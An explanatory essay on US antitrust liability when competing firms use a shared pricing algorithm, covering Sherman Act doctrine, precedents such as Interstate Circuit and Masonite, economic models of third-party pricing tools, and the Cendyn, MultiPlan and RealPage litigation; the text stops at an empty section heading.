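# Responsibility when many firms delegate the same decision to one model

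## The parties, the software and the law on agreements between competitors

A shared pricing tool is a program that recommends or sets prices for several competing businesses. An outside company builds it and sells them access. In the United States, landlords use such tools to set rents, hotels use them to set room rates, and health insurers use them to decide what to pay doctors they have no contract with. Tenants, hotel guests and doctors have sued over these uses, chiefly under the Sherman Act, the 1890 federal law against cartels and monopolies.

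In these lawsuits, several rivals asked the same program what to charge, and prices rose. The rivals did not meet, and nobody can produce a written promise between them. The court has to decide who, if anyone, is legally responsible for the higher prices. It could be the company that supplied the program, the businesses that followed its recommendations, or the businesses whose private figures went into it.

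American law treats the problem as a question of whether competitors made an agreement. A business acting alone may generally charge what it likes, but it may not agree with its competitors on prices. Judges can easily apply that rule to a cartel that keeps written records of its meetings, but they have more trouble when each business has signed a contract only with a software company.

### Who takes part

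The provider is the company that builds and supplies the software, and the users are the firms that take their prices from it. The users usually supply the data too. For example, a hotel that licenses a pricing tool has to feed its own bookings into it. Users have pooled their data when the provider combines confidential information from several competing users and uses the combined data to advise each of them.

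Tenants and hotel guests pay the prices that landlords and hotels set. In healthcare, insurers are the buyers, so a cartel among them would lower payments and hurt doctors. *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation* (Kennelly, 2025), a ruling by a federal trial judge in Illinois, sets out the doctors' case against MultiPlan, a company whose program calculates what insurers should offer doctors outside their networks. The doctors allege that MultiPlan handled more than 80% of such payments in 2019, and that it makes each payment conditional on the doctor's promise not to bill the patient for the rest. That condition puts the loss on the doctor, which helps determine who may sue, because courts allow antitrust claims, which carry triple damages, only from those the violation injures fairly directly.

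### How a pricing tool arrives at a price

The clearest public description of an ordinary tool comes from *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), a dispute over hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case. Its opinion takes the description of Cendyn's program, GuestRev, from the plaintiffs' complaint.

The hotel first sends GuestRev a continuous feed of detailed figures on its prices and occupancy. The program connects directly to the hotel's property management system, the software in which the hotel keeps its room prices.

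The tool also needs data about competitors. A companion product called RevCaster gathers the rates that other hotels publish, which a manager could also look up online. A provider could instead use rivals' private data, such as the rates guests actually paid or the number of rooms still empty. The Las Vegas hotels gave Cendyn private figures, but the plaintiffs never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's figures to advise another. Competitors can therefore give confidential data to a shared tool without pooling it. The important question is whether the tool uses one firm's data, in some form, in its recommendations to another.

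The next factor is the program's objective, the quantity it is set to maximise. The plaintiffs complained that Cendyn had moved its clients from filling rooms to maximising profit, and that this had raised rates and left more rooms empty. Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a single hotel pursuing its own profit, since economists assume that firms do so. A program set to maximise the combined profit of all its users would be calculating the prices a cartel would choose, and a court could hardly treat it like one that maximises each hotel's profit separately.

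GuestRev uses these inputs to recommend a price at least once a day, down to the level of the individual guest. A revenue manager can accept the price, override it, or make an override persist. Overriding it requires an "override permission" in the software, and the complaint did not specify which employees had one. The hotel can also switch on an "autopilot", which uploads the recommended prices without human review.

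Cendyn advertised that clients accept 90% of GuestRev's recommendations, but the court had no record of the rate at these hotels. Even if the advertised figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether managers checked the recommendations and agreed with them or had stopped checking.

MultiPlan's program, Data iSight, gives its users control at a different point, before the calculation runs. An insurer can set limits in advance, such as a cap at some multiple of what Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, would pay. According to a MultiPlan paper that Kennelly cites, insurers typically cap hospital inpatient claims at 250% of the Medicare rate and outpatient claims at 400%. Such a setting formally leaves the insurer with discretion, but leaves it with less in practice if most insurers choose the same setting and the software provider tells them so.

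Two firms can thus run similar software and keep very different amounts of control over the decision. In the most extreme case, binding delegation, the tool's output takes effect and the user has given up the power to change it. A hotel that runs the tool on autopilot has not made a binding delegation if it can turn autopilot off, and neither has a hotel that accepts 90% of the tool's recommendations.

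### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Every contract restricts what someone can do, so a literal reading would outlaw commerce, and the Supreme Court has long read the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore show an agreement, an unreasonable restraint of trade in an identifiable market resulting from that agreement, and an injury.

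How hard it is to show that a restraint is unreasonable depends on who agreed with whom. A horizontal agreement is one between competitors. Some horizontal agreements, above all price fixing, fall under the per se rule, under which the court does not consider the agreement's effects or the parties' intentions once the plaintiff proves the agreement. It is no defense that the price was fair or that the defendants' customers benefited, and a plan to fix prices breaks the law even if it fails. The prices also do not have to match, which matters a good deal for software because it gives each user a different number. Kennelly reasons that an agreement to keep prices within a range is no different from an agreement on a single figure.

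A vertical agreement is one between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, weighing its actual harm to competition against its benefits and considering the particular business, the history of the restraint and the reason for it. In 2007 the Supreme Court applied this test even to a contract in which a manufacturer set the minimum price at which a distributor could resell its goods. Defendants can argue much more under the rule of reason than under the per se rule, which leaves them almost no defense, so both sides fight hard over which rule applies.

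The contract between a provider and a single user is not horizontal, because the two do not normally compete. Kennelly treats MultiPlan's contracts with insurers as vertical. Bea declined to call Cendyn's licences to hotels vertical, reasoning that pricing software is not an input to a hotel room. On either view, plaintiffs who want the per se rule have to find something that connects the users to one another.

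Lawyers compare a hub-and-spoke conspiracy to a wheel. A central party, the hub, deals separately with several competitors, the spokes, and the competitors also have an understanding among themselves, the rim. Courts can judge the rim under the per se rule and each contract with the hub under the rule of reason. Without that understanding there are only separate contracts, and Bea quotes another appeals court for the point that "a wheel without a rim is not a single conspiracy".

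Direct evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the users themselves, is rare because it amounts to a confession by a participant. The provider's contracts prove only that each user dealt with the provider. Plaintiffs therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, which has a settled form in this area of law.

Parallel conduct, meaning that competitors acted alike, is lawful even when each firm knows what the others are doing. A petrol station, for example, can legally copy the price across the road. Section 1 prohibits rivals from agreeing not to compete, but it does not require them to compete. Identical prices might come from a conspiracy, or from a market in which each seller can see that a price cut would only lead rivals to cut their prices too, and a judge cannot tell which from the prices alone.

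Plaintiffs also need plus factors, which are circumstances that would be odd if the firms had acted independently. The strongest evidence is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, since a sensible firm wants some assurance before it takes such a risk. Exchanges of price information between competitors also count, as do market conditions that make collusion easier, such as a small number of firms and high barriers to entry. Those market conditions are not enough alone, because many concentrated industries have no cartel. Judges are supposed to weigh the circumstances together rather than dismiss them one at a time.

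Software fits this scheme imperfectly. In *MultiPlan*, Kennelly accepted the insurers' move from older payment benchmarks to MultiPlan's services as parallel conduct, although they had moved in different years and could choose different settings. The parallel act was therefore the choice of tool. That choice is very easy to prove, but it is very weak evidence that the firms had an understanding, because competitors routinely buy the same accounting software and hire the same consultants.

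### What the stage of a lawsuit does to a ruling

Most of the law on pricing software comes from rulings made early in a case, and the weight of a ruling depends heavily on the stage of the case.

A defendant can begin with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before anyone has produced evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether they plausibly describe a violation. The judge disregards bare conclusions such as "the hotels conspired", so the plaintiff has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible and not just possible. If the claim is plausible, the judge may not dismiss it because the defendants' innocent explanation seems more likely.

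When a court denies a motion to dismiss, as Kennelly mostly did for MultiPlan and the insurers in June 2025, it decides that the plaintiffs' allegations would violate the law if true, but not whether they are true. When a court grants the motion, it decides that the allegations describe no violation even if they are all true. Bea upheld a dismissal of this kind in August 2025. That Ninth Circuit opinion binds the federal trial courts of nine western states on the legal question, but it did not determine what Cendyn's software actually did. Plaintiffs in these cases are also at a disadvantage because they have to describe how a program treats confidential data before they can examine it.

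Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have exchanged documents, questioned witnesses under oath and perhaps had experts read the source code. One side, often the defendant, argues that the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that could change the outcome. If the judge agrees, the case ends without a trial. Allegations are no longer enough, so a plaintiff who says that a program pools data has to point to a document, a witness or a line of code. A summary judgment for a provider therefore provides some information about the facts, which a dismissal does not, though only about that provider's product and on the evidence in that case.

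Many cases reach neither point, because the parties settle. A settlement can involve large payments and change how a product works without a court finding that anyone did anything wrong.

### Two old cases about rivals who never met

Judges in pricing-software cases rely on two Supreme Court decisions from before the computer age. The Court decided both on evidence, not just on a complaint, which makes them firmer authority than most of the recent rulings that cite them.

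The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) began in July 1934, when R. J. O'Donnell, the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas and New Mexico, sent a letter to the local branch managers of eight film distributors. Every copy listed all eight as addressees. Together the distributors handled about three quarters of the first-class feature films shown in the country. O'Donnell's main chain, Interstate, had almost every first-run cinema in six Texas cities and paid about three quarters of the licence fees the distributors earned there.

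O'Donnell set two conditions for continuing to show the distributors' best films at his top price of 40 cents or more. When those films later moved to other cinemas, the cinemas would have to charge at least 25 cents and never show the films as half of a double bill. Most of the independent cinemas affected were charging 15 cents or less.

Each distributor then negotiated with Interstate. All of them accepted both conditions for Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio, except that one distributor had no later-run licensees in Houston to impose them on. They rejected the conditions for Austin and Galveston and a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley.

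The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial court's inference that the distributors had agreed, although the government had no witness to any agreement. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone risked losing the business and goodwill of the independent cinemas, but all eight could expect higher profits if they acted together. The conditions were a sharp break with past practice, and the Court could find no persuasive explanation except concerted action for the distributors' accepting them in only those four cities. The local managers testified that they had acted independently, but the distributors did not call the senior executives who had held the authority to decide. The Court took this as a sign that the executives' testimony would have hurt the distributors' case.

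That reasoning would have been enough to decide the case, and it closely resembles the modern search for plus factors. The Court then added a broader ground, that the government did not need to show an agreement among the distributors. It was enough that each had joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". Each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed their cooperation to work, and all of them renewed the arrangement for two more seasons once they could see that the others had joined. The Court said that competitors who accept such an invitation have conspired, even if they had no previous agreement and accepted at different times.

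A software company and its clients are comparable to O'Donnell and the distributors only if the clients knew of a common plan and the plan depended on their joining it. A distributor had little reason to accept O'Donnell's terms unless the others did, but a hotel may have every reason to buy a good forecasting tool whether or not nearby hotels do. O'Donnell was also not a neutral adviser, because Interstate was the distributors' largest customer in those cities and stood to gain from weakening the cinemas that competed with it. The Court found Interstate's separate contracts with the distributors unlawful for that reason, regardless of any agreement among the distributors themselves.

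The other precedent, *United States v. Masonite Corporation* (Douglas, 1942), concerns hardboard, a dense building panel pressed from wood chips. Masonite held patents on the material, but one of its competitors, Celotex, started making its own hardboard in 1929 and sold it for less. By 1933 Celotex was making about 12 million square feet a year. Masonite sued for infringement, lost at trial and won on appeal. In October 1933 the two companies settled by signing what they called an agency agreement, under which Celotex would sell Masonite's hardboard.

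Masonite then offered the same contract to other building-materials firms. Between October 1933 and June 1934, five of them separately signed identical versions. As each one signed, Masonite told it about the existing contracts and mailed copies of the new one to the earlier signers. Another manufacturer, Insulite, refused at first but joined early in 1935, after Masonite had sued a dealer who sold Insulite's boards. When the parties revised the contracts in 1936, they placed them in escrow, where a third party would hold them until every participant had agreed. The escrow document named all the participants.

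The contracts gave Masonite alone the right to set the minimum price at which each "agent" could sell, and to change it on ten days' notice. An agent who sold for less owed Masonite damages at a fixed rate. Masonite bound itself to the same minimum prices.

Masonite argued that a patent holder may choose its agents and set their prices. The trial court agreed, relying on an earlier decision in favour of General Electric. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the arrangement went beyond the patent privilege and violated the Sherman Act. In the passage that Kennelly quotes, the Court said that fixing prices through an express delegation to one firm was "just as illegal as the fixing of prices by direct, joint action". The Court gave no weight to the fact that the firms had negotiated only with Masonite, had not discussed it among themselves, and had not made their signatures depend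 on one another's when the scheme began. It did not need to know exactly when each firm had learned that its contract was one of a set, since they all came to understand the arrangement's purpose and scope as it went on.

*Masonite* is the closest case in the older law to rivals handing their pricing to one outsider, but judges disagree about how far it reaches. Another appeals court has read it as a ruling on the individual contracts only, with no holding on a conspiracy among the distributors. Comparisons to software can also easily overlook that Masonite made and sold hardboard itself, in competition with the firms whose prices it set. A contract between Masonite and even one of those firms was therefore an agreement between competitors. Cendyn, by contrast, rents out no hotel rooms, and Kennelly found no plausible allegation that MultiPlan competes with insurers to buy out-of-network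 care. When the provider does not compete in its users' market, the delegation to it can be horizontal only if the users are also connected with one another.

### Agreeing, pooling and giving up the decision

These cases leave three grounds on which a court might hold someone responsible when competitors share a pricing tool: the users agreed among themselves to follow it, pooled confidential data through it, or handed their pricing decisions over to it.

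Agreement among the users is the best-established basis for responsibility. Competing hotels that agree to abide by a program's recommendations have fixed prices, and Bea notes that it would not help them if each recommendation was optional. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 1960, when it upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that circulated a price list to its members. The dealers did not have to charge the list price, but agreeing to use it as a starting point was the offence. Responsibility on this basis falls on the users who agreed and on a provider that brought them together. Under *Interstate Circuit* and *Masonite*, users can form such an agreement without communicating with each other, provided that each knows it is joining a common scheme.

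Pooling data can itself supply the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), competitors told one another on request the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. They followed no schedule and often had the figures from other sources, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the reciprocal exchange was itself concerted action. A plaintiff must still show that the exchange restrained trade unreasonably. The exchange alone does not prove this, because the Court has also said that exchanging price data can make a market more efficient and more competitive.

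A pricing program complicates the matter because the provider collects every user's figures but gives each user only a recommended price, so no user need ever see a rival's data. This could be an exchange between competitors or just the work of a well-informed adviser. Bea left the question open in a footnote, remarking that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information among its licensees. Pooling also spreads responsibility, since a landlord who overrides half the recommendations has still contributed data that helps set other landlords' prices.

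Giving up the decision is the least settled of the three. *Masonite* condemned delegation by competitors who knew of one another's contracts, but it does not settle whether a firm may independently give a software company the final say over its prices. Bea expressly declined to decide whether such a binding delegation restrains trade, because the Las Vegas hotels could reject GuestRev's recommendations. The MultiPlan contracts may come closer to binding delegation. The doctors attached to their complaint a sample contract that obliges the insurer Aetna not to reduce a rate MultiPlan has negotiated on its behalf, and Kennelly thought they had plausibly alleged that MultiPlan's "recommendations" were nearer to mandates. A hotel that can override the software but never does could charge the same prices as one that has given up that power by contract, but a court would have to answer the question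 Bea left open only in the second case.

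## How a shared tool can raise prices: economic theory

Competitors can share a pricing tool without raising prices. The tool's effect on prices depends on what it calculates and how the other sellers respond. A market with two sellers is enough to show how both factors work.

### Two hotels and one tool

Suppose two hotels have no costs. Each loses guests when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival raises prices. The first hotel sells q1 = 100 − 2p1 + p2 rooms, where p1 is its own price and p2 is its rival's. The second hotel's demand follows the same formula with the two prices swapped.

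If the first hotel takes its rival's price as given, its profit, p1(100 − 2p1 + p2), is highest at p1 = (100 + p2)/4. Economists call this price the best reply to p2. When each hotel charges its best reply to the other, both charge 33.3 and earn about 2,222. A single owner charging the same price p at both hotels would sell 100 − p rooms at each. The owner would choose a price of 50, which earns 2,500 per hotel. But if one of two competing hotels charges 50, the other's best reply is 37.5.

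| First hotel's price | Second hotel's price | First hotel's profit | Second hotel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 1,875 | 2,812.5 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 2,778 |

Suppose a software company sells a tool that recommends 50 to everyone. If one hotel follows the recommendation while its rival stays at 33.3, the follower's profit falls from 2,222 to 1,667. If the rival then adjusts to 37.5, the follower earns 1,875, still less than it earned without the tool. Following the recommendation is profitable only if the rival follows it too, so it fits the plus factor that courts call acting against self-interest. Expecting the other hotel to follow is not enough to hold the price at 50, because a hotel that is certain of its rival's price gains by undercutting it. Something else has to discourage undercutting, such as fear of a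 price war or of losing the software.

A different tool could calculate each client's best reply to the prices its rivals publish. If the rival charges 50, the tool recommends 37.5 to the first hotel. If the rival uses the same tool, it then gets a recommendation of 34.4, the first hotel gets 33.6, and within a few rounds both charge 33.3. Although the hotels share a provider, guests pay what they would have paid anyway.

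### Forecasts, rivals' data and commitment

Commercial tools also forecast demand, and some use rivals' confidential data. A firm that delegates its pricing may commit itself to a rule its rivals can anticipate, and the provider has to choose what the tool maximises. Each of these can change prices, but only some need an agreement to do so. In *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, Chen (2026) argues that regulators should examine structural features like these, and that scholars have focused too narrowly on whether algorithms collude as people do.

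Forecasting demand can raise the hotels' profits without any agreement between them. Suppose the 100 in the hotels' demand is only an average, and the true figure is 80 on weak nights and 120 on strong ones, equally often. Hotels that cannot tell the nights apart charge 33.3 every night. If each builds its own forecasting tool, both charge 26.7 on weak nights and 40 on strong ones. The average price across nights is still 33.3, but each hotel's average profit rises from 2,222 to 2,311. Guests pay slightly more per room on average because the hotels sell more of their rooms on the expensive nights.

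Access to rivals' confidential data has a similar effect, but it also makes the hotels' prices move together. Suppose a conference raises the second hotel's figure to 120 while the first hotel's stays at 100. The first hotel charges 33.3 if it doesn't know this and 34.7 if it does, because it then expects the second hotel to charge more. If it knows that the second hotel is having a weak night, it charges 32. Average prices again stay the same, but a guest who finds one hotel expensive is now more likely to find the other expensive too. Rodríguez Olivera (2022) found in a two-firm model that sharing demand information in this way lets firms extract more from consumers.

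The effect of data sharing also depends on who designs the tool. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) compares firms that design their own algorithms with firms that use a common provider. Data sharing hurts consumers in both cases, but more so with a common provider. It raises total welfare, which includes firms' gains, when firms design their own algorithms and lowers it when one provider designs them all. These effects don't require the firms to agree on prices, but a court might still treat the exchange of data as an agreement in itself, as the Supreme Court did in *Container*.

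Commitment can raise prices when only one firm has software. Suppose the first hotel knows that the second has installed a program that instantly matches its price. The first hotel can no longer win guests by undercutting. It will sell 100 − p rooms at any price p, so it chooses 50, and both hotels earn 2,500 without having agreed to anything. Even the best-reply tool raises prices if the first hotel knows that its rival's software will reply automatically. The first hotel then does best to charge 35.7, the software replies with 33.9, and both hotels earn more than 2,222.

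*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues on similar grounds that pricing algorithms can harm consumers in competitive markets without collusion, and that a single firm can start the process. But price matching depends on the user leaving the software alone. When the first hotel charges 50, a manager at the second would be tempted to override the program and charge 37.5.

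### What a provider would choose to maximise

Competition authorities in Britain and Germany have raised the concern that a provider would build a price of 50 into its tool, since clients who earn more can pay more for it. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, argues in several papers that this concern is mistaken when firms decide independently whether to buy the tool.

Harrington's first published model, in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), had two firms. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) extended it to a market with many identical firms and linear demand. In the extended model, one provider can see whether demand is weak or strong. It sells a pricing tool for a flat fee, and its clients always charge the price the tool calculates. Firms without the tool can't see demand, so they charge the same price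 whether it is weak or strong.

A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the tool and its profit without it. If every other firm uses the tool that always recommends 50, a firm that also uses it earns 2,500, but a firm that declines it can charge 37.5 and earn 2,812.5. No firm deciding alone would therefore pay for the tool. More generally, a higher average price helps firms that refuse the tool more than firms that buy it, because those that refuse can undercut the others. The provider therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level.

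If the firms agree to adopt together, each compares 2,500 with the 2,222 it would earn if nobody adopted. The tool is then worth buying, and the provider designs it as a cartel manager would.

If every hotel adopts the tool, Harrington's formulas give the following prices for a market of many hotels with the demand used above. Profits are averages before any fee.

| Design of the tool | Weak night | Strong night | Average price | Profit per hotel |
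|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Each hotel designs its own | 26.7 | 40 | 33.3 | 2,311 |
| Provider, independent adoption | 23.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 2,322 |
| Provider, coordinated adoption | 40 | 60 | 50 | 2,600 |

When firms adopt the tool independently, the provider adds no average markup but makes prices swing more. A firm without the tool can undercut a high average price, but it can't undercut only on nights when demand is strong, because it doesn't know which nights those are. The wider swings therefore raise clients' profits without giving firms more reason to refuse the tool. They also hurt consumers. In the 2022 paper, outsourcing lowered consumer welfare and raised industry profit. Consumers can thus be worse off even when the firms have no agreement and the average price is unchanged.

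These models ignore the fact that users of real tools can usually override them. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) lets clients reject recommendations and lets the provider cut off any client that does. The average price stays competitive. In the hotel example, the strong-night price ranges from 40, if clients care only about the present, to 43.3, if they care a great deal about keeping the service. A threat to withdraw the software can thus have much of the effect of a binding contract, so the formal right to override is less informative than it looks. However, the model predicts that clients will follow every recommendation, and Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that real clients regularly don't.

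The absence of a markup also depends on how the provider is paid. If demand swings more widely, between 60 and 140, a tool whose prices average 50 earns each client 2,900. A client that left and undercut the tool's prices would earn 2,812.5, so it is better off staying. A provider charging a flat fee would still choose the competitive average, because it could charge 400 for a tool priced that way and only 87.5 for the high-priced one. But a provider paid a share of its clients' revenue would earn more from the high prices.

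Other theoretical results are also less reassuring. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020), an early draft, reported an anticompetitive effect even when only one firm adopts the algorithm. *Platform-Enabled Algorithmic Pricing* (Ichihashi) models a platform that attracts sellers of identical goods by offering to set their prices, and finds that competition outside the platform weakens. Harrington accepts in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a provider may sometimes have reason to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' support or even their knowledge. The 2024 result is best read as showing that sharing a provider does not automatically lead to a markup.

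### When the provider coordinates its clients

A provider that helps its clients collude has advantages over an ordinary cartel organiser. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, points out that such a provider receives clients' actual prices as part of its normal work, so it can tell almost perfectly who is cheating. It can punish a client that cheats by withdrawing the service.

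Better forecasts strengthen this kind of cartel. When demand swung between 80 and 120, a client would earn 2,812.5 by leaving a tool whose price averaged 50, compared with 2,600 by staying. When demand swung between 60 and 140, the client did better to stay, because the forecasts it would lose by leaving were worth more. Defendants can truthfully say that their software is useful, but its usefulness also makes a high price easier to sustain.

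It also weakens an argument plaintiffs often make, that no firm would give confidential data to a shared provider unless its rivals did the same. Harrington replies that a firm may benefit from the provider's skill in using its data, whatever its rivals do. Handing over data is therefore much weaker evidence of an agreement than charging 50 would be.

In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) asked what a provider would tell its clients if it wanted to maximise their joint profit. In their main model, firms sell identical products, the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market, and only the provider sees demand. Firms are most tempted to undercut when demand is strong, because they would gain more sales. In older theory, where everyone sees demand, a cartel lowers its price at such times to reduce that temptation. The provider can achieve a higher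 joint profit by hiding some information. Below some cutoff, it reveals demand and recommends the monopoly price for that level of demand. Above the cutoff, it reveals only that demand is high and always recommends the same price.

Prices therefore stop responding to demand when it is high, and at some levels of demand they exceed what a fully informed monopolist would charge. More accurate forecasts hurt consumers whenever they would hurt a monopolist's customers. Earlier studies reached more mixed conclusions, but they assumed the provider passed on everything it knew.

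Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the provider does best by revealing everything, rather than hiding information, when products are differentiated and demand curves are straight lines, as in the hotel example. They assume that the provider serves its clients' joint interest, but concede that a company selling software to independent buyers may have a different aim.

### Harrington's test for an agreement

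Harrington's 2024 test uses clients' average price to distinguish coordinated from independent adoption. The price should rise with the number of competitors using the tool if firms adopt by agreement, because fewer outsiders remain to undercut them, but should not depend on that number if firms adopt independently. In the hotel example with coordinated adoption, clients' average price is 39.0 when half the hotels use the tool, 43.5 when three quarters do, and 50 when all do. With independent adoption, it is 33.3 at all three levels.

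The model also predicts that coordinated clients charge more than non-clients, and that non-clients raise their prices as adoption grows. Harrington prefers to look at clients' own prices, since non-clients may react slowly and clients may have lower costs. An investigator would need to know who uses the tool and what they charge, and would compare those prices across cities or years with different adoption rates. Harrington cites a study of German petrol stations, which found the predicted rise, as proof that the method is workable.

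The test can miss an agreement if expensive hotels adopt first, because the average price may then fall as cheaper ones join. It can also wrongly indicate an agreement if the data cover only nights of strong demand, when prices will rise with adoption even without an agreement. The test cannot identify which clients took part, and it fails if every firm in the market, including those that don't use the tool, has already agreed. It doesn't apply to a market of two firms, because a coordinated scheme there has no intermediate level of adoption. A provider could also redesign its tool to pass, although Harrington expects the loss of profit to limit this.

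A more serious problem is that prices can rise with adoption for reasons outside the model. Harrington's algorithm responds to demand and not to rivals' prices, but price-matching software could raise prices as it spread through a market, without any agreement between firms. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes two short-sighted firms that independently update their pricing algorithms and still repeatedly drift to collusive prices. It concludes that such increases are not evidence of collusion without further evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm.

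Harrington's second version of the test uses that kind of information. An auditor feeds the algorithm many demand conditions at different adoption rates and records the prices. In the hotel example, as adoption rises from almost nobody to everybody, the tool designed for independent buyers lowers its weak-night price from 28.3 to 23.3 and raises its strong-night price from 38.3 to 43.3. The tool designed for a cartel starts from the same prices and raises both, to 40 and 60. Price increases under nearly all demand conditions therefore point to an agreement. Sethi (2026) goes further in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that algorithms ease the problems of proof and remedy that have kept courts from condemning tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement.

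Both versions assume a single provider. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) argue that prices may align even when rivals use several competing providers. In that case, one provider's adoption rate could reveal little. Harrington and Ortner treat competition between providers as an open question. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data company retained him after he had begun the 2024 study, which no party funded.

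The price test may be most useful at the start of a lawsuit, because plaintiffs can sometimes run it on public data. Harrington suggests that a shared provider and prices that rise with adoption could together make a claim of agreement plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs can audit the algorithm only after the defendants have had to hand it over.

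## Rulings on allegations: rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to many of the largest landlords in the United States. In October 2022 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published the investigation that set off the lawsuits against RealPage. Former RealPage employees told its reporters that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. In one Seattle postcode, ten management firms ran 70% of the apartments in larger buildings, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of them.

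RealPage confirmed that it fed landlords' private rent data into the software. It said that landlords saw only aggregated, anonymous figures about their competitors, and that the software gave more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to rivals' rents. The reporters found it hard to tell how much the software had raised rents, because housing was also scarce.

### How the plaintiffs said the software worked

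The most detailed account is *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice's amended complaint against RealPage and several large landlords. It quotes internal documents and testimony, but it is one side's account, and neither of the judges discussed below had it.

RealPage sold three pricing programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, used rivals' private data. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied mainly on competitor information that landlords entered themselves.

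Landlords using the first two programs sent RealPage nightly updates on the rent tenants paid after discounts, the terms of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage collected similar data from landlords who used its other products. The combined data covered more than 16 million apartments, although the two programs priced only about 3 million. Many landlords therefore helped price their rivals' apartments without using either program.

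AI Revenue Management used the pool at three stages. First, RealPage trained the program's models of supply and demand on millions of leases and applied the results to every client in the country. Each night, the program then recommended a rent for each group of similar apartments in a building. It chose comparable buildings nearby, estimated the range of rents they received, and forecast whether the client's apartments would fill on schedule. Even when they were filling as planned, it could recommend an increase because competitors' rents had gone up. Finally, it set a price for each apartment and length of lease, charging more for leases that would end when many other apartments were due to become vacant.

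According to the government, the program treated the bottom of the competitors' range as a hard floor but could recommend rents above the top. If so, the software was not calculating each landlord's best reply, because the best reply can be to undercut every competitor. RealPage has since agreed, in a settlement with the Department of Justice, to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases.

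A property manager could accept all of a day's recommendations at once, but had to give a written reason for each one rejected. The reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's supervisor. RealPage also urged landlords to switch on automatic acceptance. A former executive, however, told ProPublica that staff normally challenged 10% to 20% of recommendations, and that accepting them all was like working blindfolded.

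Landlords also met through the RealPage User Group, which grew from 10 members in 2003 to more than 1,000. Two of its subcommittees dealt with revenue management, the industry's term for this kind of pricing, and held invitation-only meetings at RealPage's annual conference. The government alleged that landlords discussed competitively sensitive subjects at user group meetings.

### Handing over data as evidence of an agreement

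In December 2023 the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled on two complaints in *In re RealPage* (2023). It allowed the complaint from tenants of ordinary apartment buildings to go ahead and dismissed the one from tenants of private student housing.

Each landlord had a written contract with RealPage, so the hard question for Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw was whether the landlords had agreed with one another. The tenants' most striking quotation came from an executive at the landlord ECI, who said in RealPage's promotional material that "we are all technically competitors" but that the program LRO "helps us to work together". Crenshaw counted this as significant circumstantial evidence, but not as direct evidence, because a court would still have to infer that the landlords were working together for an unlawful purpose. The quotation may be weaker evidence than it seems,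 since LRO was the program that, on the government's later account, did not depend on pooled private data.

The tenants also alleged that RealPage's clients no longer cut rents to keep their buildings full. According to the tenants' analysis, vacancy rates explained 83% of the variation in Atlanta rents from 2011 to 2016 but only 19.3% from 2016 to 2022. Crenshaw accepted this change of strategy as parallel conduct. Graphs of rising rents in nine cities did not help the tenants, because rents had risen in much the same way before the alleged conspiracy began in 2016.

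Crenshaw found it "most persuasive" that each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would require the landlord's competitors to do the same and would use everyone's data to recommend rents. On this reasoning, a landlord gains from contributing its data only if it benefits from its rivals' data in return. The tenants alleged that RealPage showed each client a list of the competing buildings whose data it used, and let the client request additions.

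Inferring an agreement from the data is open to Harrington's objection that a firm may profit from a provider's analysis of its data whatever its rivals do. The lists of competitors make the inference stronger here than it would be for a firm that only uploads its records to a vendor. Even so, the data are most directly evidence of an agreement to pool information, and an agreement on rents requires a further inference. Later in the opinion, Crenshaw described the landlords' agreement in the narrower way, as one to contribute data for use in pricing each other's apartments.

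### Why the Tennessee court chose the rule of reason

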